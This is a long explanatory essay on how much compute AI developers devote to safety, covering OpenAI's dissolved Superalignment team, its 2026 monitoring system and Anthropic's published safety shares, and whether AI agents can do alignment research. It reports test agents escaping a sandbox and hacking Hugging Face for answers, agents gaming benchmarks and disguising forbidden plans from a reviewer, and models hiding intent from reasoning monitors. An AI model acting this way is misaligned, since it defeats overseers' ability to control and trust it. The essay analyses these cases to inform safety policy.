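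OpenAI's leaders may also have changed their minds about the danger. In the New Yorker article, Altman said that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* treats this remark as the best account so far of why so many safety researchers left. Altman defended his shifting commitments by saying that things change extremely quickly in AI. Many experts would have agreed that the original fear was excessive. Goldman cites three prominent AI researchers, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who considered talk of a threat to humanity overhyped and thought AGI was decades away.

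The timing doesn't fit well with a sincere change of mind about the danger of superintelligence, though that would be a respectable reason to cut a research programme. The team was short of compute within months of the announcement, and in May 2024 Altman and Brockman were still saying in public that safety work had to increase. If they had concluded that superintelligence was less dangerous than OpenAI had claimed, they could have withdrawn the pledge and said why.

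The simplest account that fits the evidence is that nobody who controlled the chips ever turned the pledge into an allocation. OpenAI announced a number but left it out of the budget process, so the team had to compete for compute. Sutskever's influence may have helped at first, but once it was gone, nothing protected the team from more urgent demands.

### The case for merging the team

OpenAI's decision to fold the team into its wider research division had some outside support. Several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team from the rest of research may have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them" dynamic. Capability researchers can come to see the safety team as a group that uses up chips and raises objections, and safety researchers can lose touch with how the company trains its models.

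There was also a technical argument for moving safety researchers into other teams. An alignment method protects people only if those who train the company's models use it, and they are more likely to use it if its inventors work beside them. Leike had accepted part of this argument in 2023, when he said that other groups might be better at scaling up what his team invented. Altman and Brockman's wish for "harmony of safety and capabilities" was not absurd on its face. Researchers who had spent months requesting flex compute might even have got more chips by joining a group with a larger allocation.

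The Information also noted that the new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power, which was a reason for suspicion. Whatever its effect on the research, the merger eliminated the one group with a claim to the pledged compute. A separate team could compare its allocation with the promised 20 percent and complain. Once its members had scattered, an outsider checking whether OpenAI was keeping its promise would first have to find out which of their new projects counted toward it.

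The work depended in large part on researchers staying, and many left. Kokotajlo told Goldman that by August 2024 only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained at OpenAI. This is his own estimate and covers more than the Superalignment team. Collin Burns, the first author of the weak-to-strong paper, had left, as had Schulman, who in May had seemed about to take over the work. Kokotajlo described the departures as people "individually giving up", though he could not speak for all their reasons. He also said that researchers faced a chilling effect when they tried to publish on the risks of AGI. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

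Some of the work continued. Kokotajlo, who still had friends at the company, said some former members of the team had moved to other groups where they could pursue similar projects.

### Later safety teams

OpenAI's first new safety body after the dissolution was the Safety and Security Committee, announced on 28 May 2024. It had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. At first it consisted of Altman and three other directors, half of the eight-person board to which it reported. In August OpenAI added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to the board. A committee like this can recommend holding back a model, but it is not a research group and could not replace the Superalignment team in finding out how to align a superintelligent system.

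thezvi notes that OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on how well the company and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. In 2026, press reports said that OpenAI had ended its Mission Alignment team, a small group that explained the company's mission to its staff and the public. Neither team replaced Superalignment, since neither was set up to invent alignment methods, and neither had been publicly promised compute. Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's findings says that OpenAI closed most of its safety teams. The New Yorker also found that OpenAI no longer lists safety among its "most significant activities" on the form it files with the US tax authorities.

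A company can close a team and keep its work, so counting closed teams can mislead. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon made this point after the New Yorker article appeared, in comments reproduced by thezvi. He wrote that he was on OpenAI's alignment team, which still existed and was "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs" in the company. When OpenAI dissolves a team, he said, the reason usually has more to do with people than with the work. He said his team worked on detecting deceptive behaviour, training models to confess to misconduct, and supervising the reasoning that models write out before they answer. He thought that anyone who dismissed this work would have dismissed the original team's as well.

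thezvi half agrees. He accepts that the work is useful but regards most of it as improving present models in the hope that the methods will carry over to much stronger ones, and he never thought that this would be enough for superintelligence. On his view, the Superalignment team's own plan had the same weakness.

Roon's remark is the best evidence that alignment research at OpenAI recovered some of its standing after 2024. He belongs to the team he was praising, but he is in a position to know, and he had little to gain by inventing a claim that hundreds of colleagues could check. However, he gave no figure. A program can be one of the most compute-rich at OpenAI and still have a small share of the total, because the company's compute had grown many times over since the pledge.

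## What have AI developers promised and spent since?

In August and September 2026, OpenAI published an estimate of how much compute it takes to monitor its most capable models, and Anthropic published a measurement of how much of its research compute had gone to safety in one week of July. Neither company promised to keep its figure at that level. Developers' promises since 2023 have mostly been about how they will test and monitor their models, when they will hold one back, and how much money they will give to others.

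### OpenAI's changes of August 2026

Two events led OpenAI to slow down. In July 2026, during a test of how well its AI agents could attack computer systems, the agents used a previously unknown bug to escape their sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, trying to get the answers to their test, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. On 7 August, OpenAI got strong results from early tests of Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. The company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems by itself.

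OpenAI announced its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This method trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards in smaller runs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called this the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

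She also reported that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing once a model reached the Critical level. So OpenAI at least partly acted on this promise, though it never carried out its compute pledge. The promise had a trigger, and OpenAI's own tests showed when a model was close to it. But the two-week pause covered only some of the company's work, and OpenAI was already rewriting the framework.

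OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI later restored a more limited way to run code and then assessed jobs one by one. Engineers had to move each job to an environment with stronger isolation, tighter network limits and fewer standing permissions. In mid-August a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

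The Superalignment team had lacked this kind of priority. For some weeks, space in secure environments was scarce at OpenAI, and the company offered it to safety researchers first. The benefit is hard to measure because OpenAI did not say how many chips it covered, and priority matters little once the shortage ends. The new rules had also interrupted the work of alignment researchers, among others, so part of the benefit was a shorter delay. Several senior alignment researchers had recently left the company, according to an Axios report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

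### How the monitoring works

Before August, OpenAI closely monitored only its highest-risk work. For any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, it then extended this monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tool use. After the Astra results, it extended it to every other use of Astra with tools.

The system uses classifiers, which are programs trained to sort inputs into categories, to check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). The classifiers pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which examines the model's actions, any reasoning it has written out, and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to get around the safeguards. OpenAI wants alerts to reach its staff within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes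 to show that a serious alert is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

OpenAI said this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored, with some variation between workloads. Inference here means any running of a model, including its attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. A spokesperson told The Register that the cost reflected internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers.

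Mia Glaese, a research leader at OpenAI, told reporters the company would meet higher safety standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development". Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine. He said how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment.

OpenAI has since extended the monitoring. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal use with tools. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. These promises cover procedure, and a developer could keep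 all of them while spending very little on research into aligning its next model.

### Why this 20 percent is not the 20 percent of 2023

OpenAI's 2023 and 2026 figures are easy to confuse because they are the same number. The 2023 figure was a share of all the compute OpenAI had secured by that July, while the 2026 figure is a share of the inference OpenAI is monitoring. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, points out that the monitored inference is only part of the company's internal inference, though he still calls the 2026 figure a substantial compute tax.

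Nobody outside OpenAI can convert the overhead into a share of its total compute, because the company did not say how much of its compute it monitors. If monitored inference took up 10 percent of the total, monitoring would use 2 percent, and if it took up half, monitoring would use 10 percent. The November expansion probably increased the compute used for monitoring, unless OpenAI found a more efficient method.

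The purposes differ too. In 2023 OpenAI wanted to learn how to train systems smarter than people to pursue the right goals, whereas monitoring is meant to catch a model that is already misbehaving. Monitoring is useful and may give alignment researchers good examples to study, but it cannot replace their work. Part of the monitoring system relies on a model writing out its reasoning honestly. Earlier OpenAI research found that monitoring this reasoning does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges the risk and says OpenAI has designed its training to reduce it.

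The 2023 amount is also fixed, whereas the amount spent on monitoring grows with the company, because each additional agent needs watching. A developer that counted monitoring as safety research could therefore report a rising safety budget just by doing more capability research, even in a year when its alignment team received no extra chips.

The monitoring overhead is OpenAI's estimate of what monitoring requires, not a promise to spend a fifth on it. A lower overhead would often be good news, since engineers might have found a more efficient classifier that worked just as well. A lower share for safety research is harder to interpret.

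Readers of the 2023 pledge often lost track of what its percentage was measured against, and something similar has begun to happen with the overhead. Forlini described the overhead as an extra 20 percent compute burden on "aspects of training", which is close but omits that the 20 percent is measured against monitored inference.

### What Anthropic spends

Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had no need to slow down, citing a 186-page risk report and arguing that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Heath suggests three possible reasons for the contrast with OpenAI: Anthropic's alignment research might be ahead, its internal models might be less capable and so show fewer problems, or it might have seen warning signs it had not discussed.

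A month later Anthropic reported that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety. The sample ran from 13 to 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic plans to publish such measurements regularly, but that promise does not include a minimum share for safety. It expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together, which suggests that it sees its present allocation as partly a response to its rivals.

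A single week is a small sample, and the safety share can vary a lot. It looks smaller, for example, in any week when a large training run is under way. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also noted that compute is an imperfect measure of effort, because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips.

In the same release, the safety share for research that AI systems carried out was 12 percent. If this AI-driven research had used half of all research compute, its safety work alone would account for the full 6 percent, leaving none for safety work elsewhere, so it must have used less than half. If it used a quarter, safety received 4 percent of the remaining compute, a third of the rate in AI-driven research. One possible reason for the lower rate is that the remaining compute includes the big training runs,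 which count as capability research.

These are shares of a total given in Anthropic's accounts. The table combines spending figures from Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* and The Indian Express with the limits that Gan takes from the prospectus.

| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $7.3 billion | $8.95 billion |
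| Paying customers, at most | 38% (about $2.8 billion) | 27% (about $2.4 billion) |
| Everything else, at least | 62% (about $4.5 billion) | 73% (about $6.5 billion) |
| Safety research | inside "everything else" | inside "everything else" |

The last row, "Everything else", is disappointing because it groups safety research with capability research, the free version of Claude and Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic does not separate safety research from the others because it plans its compute as one total. A reader of audited accounts could therefore learn only that safety research received between 0 and 73 percent.

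The accounts and the July measurement together give a rough dollar estimate of safety spending. The prospectus figures that Gan cites do not separate free users from research, so the estimate has to assume a share for free users. If they took 7 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, about two thirds of the spending, or $5.9 billion, was left for research and internal use. If all of that was research and the July week was typical, safety's 6 percent share was about $350 million over the six months. The true figure would be lower if much of the internal use was unrelated to research, and higher if Anthropic had split the work that served safety and capability equally, instead of counting it all as capability.

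OpenAI's 2023 pledge was worth perhaps $250 million a year, by The New Yorker's valuation. Anthropic made no comparable pledge but appears to be spending at more than twice that rate. However, AI developers' compute budgets have grown so fast that comparing dollar amounts across years makes later spending look like a greater commitment than it is. Gan notes that Anthropic's quarterly compute bill rose from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A company whose compute bill quadruples in a year could halve the share it gives to safety and still double its safety spending.

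Besides using compute for safety, Anthropic has given up sales and time. Gan reports that, in its prospectus, Anthropic says it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of some models so that its safety measures could keep up. thezvi still thinks the prospectus understates both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That may be partly because Anthropic wrote it for investors, who would bear the financial costs. But an investor who relied on the prospectus when buying stock would have no reason to expect Anthropic to reserve a fixed share of its resources for safety, and might object if it did so later.

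OpenAI has not yet published accounts of this kind, so outsiders rely on estimates. Epoch AI's figures, which Gan collects, suggest that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and, as mentioned above, half in 2025. These figures also include safety without showing its share.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

In September 2026 Google (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models. Internal teams are to make sure the controls work, independent auditors are to assess them, and a committee of each company's board is to oversee the results.

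Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research and does not say who should give any up. A signatory could therefore comply with a safety share of 1 percent or 30 percent. Complying will probably take some of the companies' compute, because monitoring requires it, but that use is much more like OpenAI's overhead of August 2026 than its pledge of 2023.

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, and announced that a safe superintelligence would be its only product. He and his cofounders planned to advance safety and capabilities together, so the company could claim that all its compute serves safety, while a sceptic could say that all of it serves capability. The stated priority may well be sincere, but outsiders have nothing to measure. OpenAI's 2023 promise had its ambiguities, but it was more useful because it treated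 alignment as a separate activity that could have its own chips.

### Money for researchers outside

Some of the largest sums that companies announce for safety never reach their own safety teams. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health and to what it calls AI resilience, which means protection against the risks that AI creates. It then planned to spend $1 billion in 2026, a rate at which the full commitment would take 25 years to spend. Neither sum is a budget for safety research, because medical research is a large part of the foundation's purpose and resilience can cover much more than alignment.

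OpenAI has also given $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a British-led fund that pays independent researchers to work on alignment. This is less than the $10 million in outside grants that accompanied the Superalignment team in 2023. On the rough estimate above, Anthropic spends $7.5 million on compute for safety research in about four days.

Anthropic has made its own outside commitment of $200 million for work with governments on how AI is changing economies and societies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That work has little to do with whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend.

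Grants are easier to verify than promised chips because the recipient is outside the company and can tell whether the money has arrived. The Superalignment team, by contrast, had to wait for its managers to act on the 20 percent promise. Grants can also fund research that a company would rather not do, such as a study critical of the company's methods.

But outside researchers usually cannot examine models before release, and OpenAI is most worried about its unreleased models. Sam Altman told Heath that these showed "various degrees of misalignment". Studying that behaviour requires access to the models and compute to run them on, and grant money provides neither. A developer that increased its grants while cutting resources for its internal safety team might therefore end up with less of the research it most needs, even if its total safety spending rose.

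### What outsiders can estimate

Because companies publish so little, one approach is to count what they do publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog post from January 2026, compares how much of each company's published research concerns safety with the company's reputation among people who worry about AI safety. It ranks Anthropic first by reputation, followed by Google DeepMind and OpenAI at about the same level, with Meta and xAI further down.

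Most surprisingly, Anthropic's share fell steadily. The author concluded that the company's reputation for safety came mostly from its work around 2023, but also suggested that the fall might only reflect more publishing by product teams, such as the one behind the programming tool Claude Code, while Anthropic does as much safety research as before.

A commenter raised a deeper problem with the method when the author posted the piece on a forum. Companies publish little of the research that makes their frontier models more capable, because it would help competitors. They are freer to publish safety research and work in other sciences, and Google DeepMind does a lot of the latter. So *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* measures what companies are willing to publish. The author replied that successful capability research should eventually be published, perhaps after six months, but the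 commenter thought that frontier developers rarely share it.

Suppose 6 of a company's 100 research projects are about safety, and it publishes 5 of those and 15 of the other 94. Safety then makes up 25 percent of its publications but 6 percent of its projects. If the company later publishes 45 of the other projects instead of 15, safety falls to 10 percent of its publications, although its research hasn't changed. A count of publications could therefore greatly overstate safety's share of research and still show a decline that didn't happen.

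The author accepted that treating every post as equal was a weakness, and thought it would be better to count preprints (papers released before peer review) instead of blog posts and weight each by its number of authors or some other measure of effort. That would give a rough count of the people doing safety research. It would also complement a figure for compute, since Anthropic has pointed out that some of this research needs experts more than chips. But it would work less well each year as AI systems take over more of the research, because readers can't tell from the number of authors how many agents worked on a paper. Anthropic already has several times as many agents at work as employees.

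## Can the labour of AI systems be reserved for safety?

Several developers expect AI systems to do much of the safety research that people could not finish in time. OpenAI built its 2023 research programme on that idea and still holds it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and that the same system could work on safety and alignment. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asks whether models that already help build their successors could also speed up alignment research.

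If the plan works, AI systems will do most of the safety research during a takeoff, so a promise about safety research will be worth little unless it covers their labour.

### Why use AI systems for alignment research?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a careful case for the plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Like others who expect a takeoff, he fears that human experts would be too slow to keep up with capability research sped up by AI. His earlier essay, *AI for AI safety*, argued for directing AI labour to safety in particular, since AI labour that speeds up everything equally does not help safety catch up.

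He thinks developers should aim first for an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Leike. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build the superintelligence without help, they could also build the MVP, and would then have fast researchers for the remaining work. Even if they couldn't, they might still be able to build the MVP. They could let the automated research run and step in only when they found a problem, without handing everything over to it.

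This is a good argument for making the MVP the target, but it does not show that anyone will reach it or make enough use of it. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do expert alignment research, so some developer would probably have had a capable enough system for a while before a disaster. That developer could still fail to get honest, competent research out of the system, or could get good research but devote too little compute, staff and time to it. Carlsmith calls such shortages an extremely serious problem and says he has no clever answer. Reserving AI labour in advance is one possible answer.

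### What a pledge of AI labour consists of

Reserving AI labour means reserving compute, but how much useful research comes out depends on three other things as well:

useful safety labour = compute allotted × agents per unit of compute × quality of the permitted model × share of output that survives checking

The number of agents per unit of compute has to allow for the chips that their experiments use. Quality is how good an hour's work by the permitted model is compared with an hour's work by the company's best model. Output passes checking if a competent reviewer would rely on it.

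Suppose a company assigns 50,000 chips to AI-run research and reserves a fifth of them for safety. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Agents per chip, allowing for experiments | 2 | 2 |
| Quality of the permitted model | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of output that survives checking | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Useful labour, in fully productive agents | 3,000 | 48,000 |

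Safety gets 20 percent of the compute but only about 6 percent of the useful labour. If the safety agents could use the best model, and it took no more compute to run, their useful labour would double to 6,000. If the same share of their output passed checking as in capability research, it would double again to 12,000, a fifth of the new total. The company could make both changes without giving safety more chips.

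A promise of compute therefore fixes only one of the four numbers. A promise of agent-hours fixes the product of the first two, and a company could keep it by running its cheapest model. The compute used per agent-hour also varies. Anthropic's April trial used about $22 of compute per agent-hour, while a later experiment cost roughly $4 per agent-hour in inference. The two figures may not cover the same costs, but agents that think longer or run bigger experiments use more chips.

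A safety team can also suddenly lose permission to use a model. When OpenAI confined Astra to secure environments in August, a safety team without access to them would have had to use a weaker model, even if it had plenty of agent-hours.

### How much AI labour is there?

By mid-August the median member of OpenAI's research organisation, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's prices for outside customers, and the person at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to about $150,000 and $1.75 million a year, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices. OpenAI says median use in the research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026.

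OpenAI also compared its agents' total running time with its people's total working time. Before June the agents' total was smaller. By mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this more than three days of research output for each day of human work, but the ratio measures running time, and an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

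Of the two companies, only Anthropic has published a split between safety and capability. Safety received 12 percent of the compute behind its AI-run research. If its 30,000 agents were divided the same way, about 3,600 would have been working on safety. This is a rough guess, because the figures come from different months and the agents also do ordinary engineering.

Press accounts differ on what the split covers. Soni and Mint both refer to safety work. In the Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary says the same compute goes to safety monitoring. If Ghaffary is right, many of those 3,600 agents would be monitoring other agents, and few would be researching how to align the next model. The broader description seems more likely, since two of the three accounts use it.

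OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of task, such as writing code, monitoring training runs or planning, and high-level planning made up a minimal part. It did not publish a breakdown by purpose, so outsiders can't tell how many of its 3.1 agent-workdays went to safety.

### What agents have achieved

In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They chose ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). For each fault they picked a small open model that had it and set five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, to train it out.

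Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks. The agent used the result to propose a better method and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

To guard against cheating and overfitting, the experimenters kept the test questions from the agents, and the scoring program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The experimenters also hid one benchmark entirely, to check whether a fix worked beyond the tests the agents had used to develop it. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods that Chen and colleagues picked for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

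They then compared the agents with 28 human researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for the humans.

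The comparison favoured the agents. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing how they did. They also supplied only about four ideas per fault, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of that many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. Chen and colleagues make both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. Perhaps the more useful finding is that thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which they didn't, so on this kind of problem the agents needed little direction.

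The agents were also cheap to run. Five of them working for the full 48 hours cost about $960 in inference, not counting the cost of the chips used for training. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so eight hours' work on a single idea cost $1,200.

The fixes for all ten faults lowered the models' scores on a test of following instructions, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The check on general abilities did not detect this because it used too few questions to distinguish drops of that size from noise. A company training a commercial model would probably not accept such a loss.

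Another trial was closer to what developers will need in a takeoff. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the fully trained, released Opus 4.8. A weaker model therefore did much of the job of aligning a stronger one. But it was only slightly weaker, at 156 against 158 on Epoch AI's capability index, so the result doesn't show that it could align a far more capable system.

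In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton reported in *A3* that an agent could reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with minimal human help.

### Research without a score

The agents in these experiments always had a number to improve. Much of the research that safety depends on has no such number, and the evidence there is worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent with six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips and web access. The researchers who had spent months on each question then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

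One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas, a topic close to alignment research. The other was about how to notice when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data.

The agents ran on Opus 4.8, which had done so well on the ten faults. This time the authors rejected both papers, scoring one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

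The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of rethinking the research. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds.

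Both agents also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so more compute would not have helped these two papers. This weakens the case for supporting safety research by promising it compute.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the runs with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, and it failed in nearly all the same ways. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which could well do better. On the engineering side, the agents repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who made a forecast on this point had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors.

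The share of output that passes checking therefore depends heavily on the task. It can be high enough with a good benchmark to make agents far cheaper than people, but it was close to zero for the same model in the same summer on an open question. New kinds of misbehaviour tend to be more like the open question because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a fault that first appears in the most capable models has no benchmark yet. Some faults may also appear only after an agent has been working for days, so each attempt at a fix takes much longer than half an hour.

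### Is alignment research harder to automate than capability research?

Many critics of the plan accept that agents can run useful experiments but doubt that anyone will be able to tell good alignment research from bad. One reader, replying to the online copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argued that capability research eventually leads to things people can count, such as revenue, whereas people have to judge alignment for themselves and may get it wrong. A developer can also try again after a failed capability project, which may be impossible after a failure of alignment. If so, capability research may be inherently easier to automate, and no amount of effort would close the gap.

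Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He sorts research by how people check it. In some fields, including much of capability research, the researcher only has to improve a number. Much of alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which experts can judge whether an experiment supports a claim. But some of it is conceptual, like philosophy, and people can check it only by thinking hard and have often failed to agree on the answer. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the methods for checking everything else. He is somewhat reassured that other sciences, and capability research itself, also have to check the work of AI systems. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to solve the problem, though possibly not soon enough.

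Kirgis and colleagues report results that only partly fit this picture. They could easily tell that the agents' papers were bad, and were confident in their scores. The agents fell short at an earlier stage, because they could not produce good ordinary science.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more concerned about research that looks good but isn't. Their 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argues that alignment research contains many tasks with no clear standard of success, which people supervise poorly. A developer that automated these tasks could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment, and deploy a misaligned system because of it. This could happen even if the agents were not scheming, which the paper defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.

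Scheming would make matters worse, because a system could sabotage the research or hold back its best work, and its supervisors might conclude that the problem was simply hard. Chen and colleagues' agents showed a much milder form of dishonesty, cheating in 39 of their 1,601 methods. In 26 cases the agent re-ran the same model hoping for a luckier score. In ten it copied the format of a benchmark into the training data, and in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it (some cases involved more than one of these). No cheating method ended up among the reported results. But the agents weren't trying very hard to hide the cheating, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and the model that confirmed it, Opus 4.8, was the same one that had cheated.

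If many AI agents were reserved for safety work, they would probably work in teams, which may add to the risk. In research summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. Supervisors are also losing one of their best tools, the reasoning that models write out. Kahn reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers it less and less reliable as evidence, because advanced models can manipulate it and sometimes don't need it.

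A careful developer might therefore keep its newest model away from alignment research and use an older one that it understands better. This is a legitimate reason for the 0.5 in the invented example. But if the developer let capability researchers use the newest model in the meantime, caution alone could cause safety to fall behind.

### The limit set by human review

For now, people make the final judgement on safety research. Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because each needed days of work from experts on its question. An agent that works for six days saves less labour than it seems to if an expert must then spend several more days judging its work.

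Computer scientists know the general problem as Amdahl's law. If people still have to do a tenth of a job, even infinitely fast machines can make the whole job at most ten times as fast. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates that AI speeds up engineering by a factor of about 1.6, but overall AI progress by a factor of only about 1.15.

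People can oversee many agents if they review only the worst cases. Anthropic's system for reviewing what agents have done flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks and passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people, according to Mint. Reviewing so few may be enough to catch sabotage if nearly all the flags are false alarms. It isn't enough to decide whether research is correct, because someone has to judge every result the company intends to rely on.

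Suppose the invented company's 20,000 safety agents each produce one result a week, and its 100 experts can each check five a week. The experts check 500 results, or 2.5 percent of the total. If the company doubles the safety team's chips, the agents produce 40,000 results and the experts still check 500. The company would have doubled its contribution on paper without getting any more safety research that it could trust.

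AI reviewers could help, but nobody has shown that they are good enough. In Kirgis and colleagues' runs, the reviewers found many of the faults that human experts found later, but they listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, so we can't tell whether it would recognise a good paper. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

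To use less human labour, Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people then refine the most promising ones. An expert would have to think hard once for each problem instead of once for each of 150 attempts. I see no reason in their results to doubt that this works for faults like sycophancy.

 The approach does depend on someone having built a good benchmark, and on the benchmark measuring the right thing.

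### Moving agents to safety at a set point

A developer can give a thousand agents new instructions almost at once. Supporters of the plan can therefore argue that a company need not reserve much AI labour today, as long as it moves the agents to safety research once they are capable enough and cheap enough to run.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in shows that a company can redirect resources within weeks. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute for its Astra reinforcement learning experiments went to testing safety and security improvements. The newsletter MTS also reports that Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI researcher, said his job and those of many colleagues were shifting towards aligning the models.

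In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August, the chips allotted to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by another 59.2 percent. The chips allotted to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. OpenAI concluded that compute barred from one use will naturally flow to others. So a rule that stops dangerous work does not by itself supply safety researchers with chips, and a promise to redirect AI labour has to specify where that labour will go.

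The company would also have to move agents to safety research when it least wanted to. Simon Lermen argues in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* that automation will speed up capability research more than alignment, and that oversight will break down as the number of agents grows. If so, the company would give up a lot of capability progress for a little alignment progress with each agent it moved.

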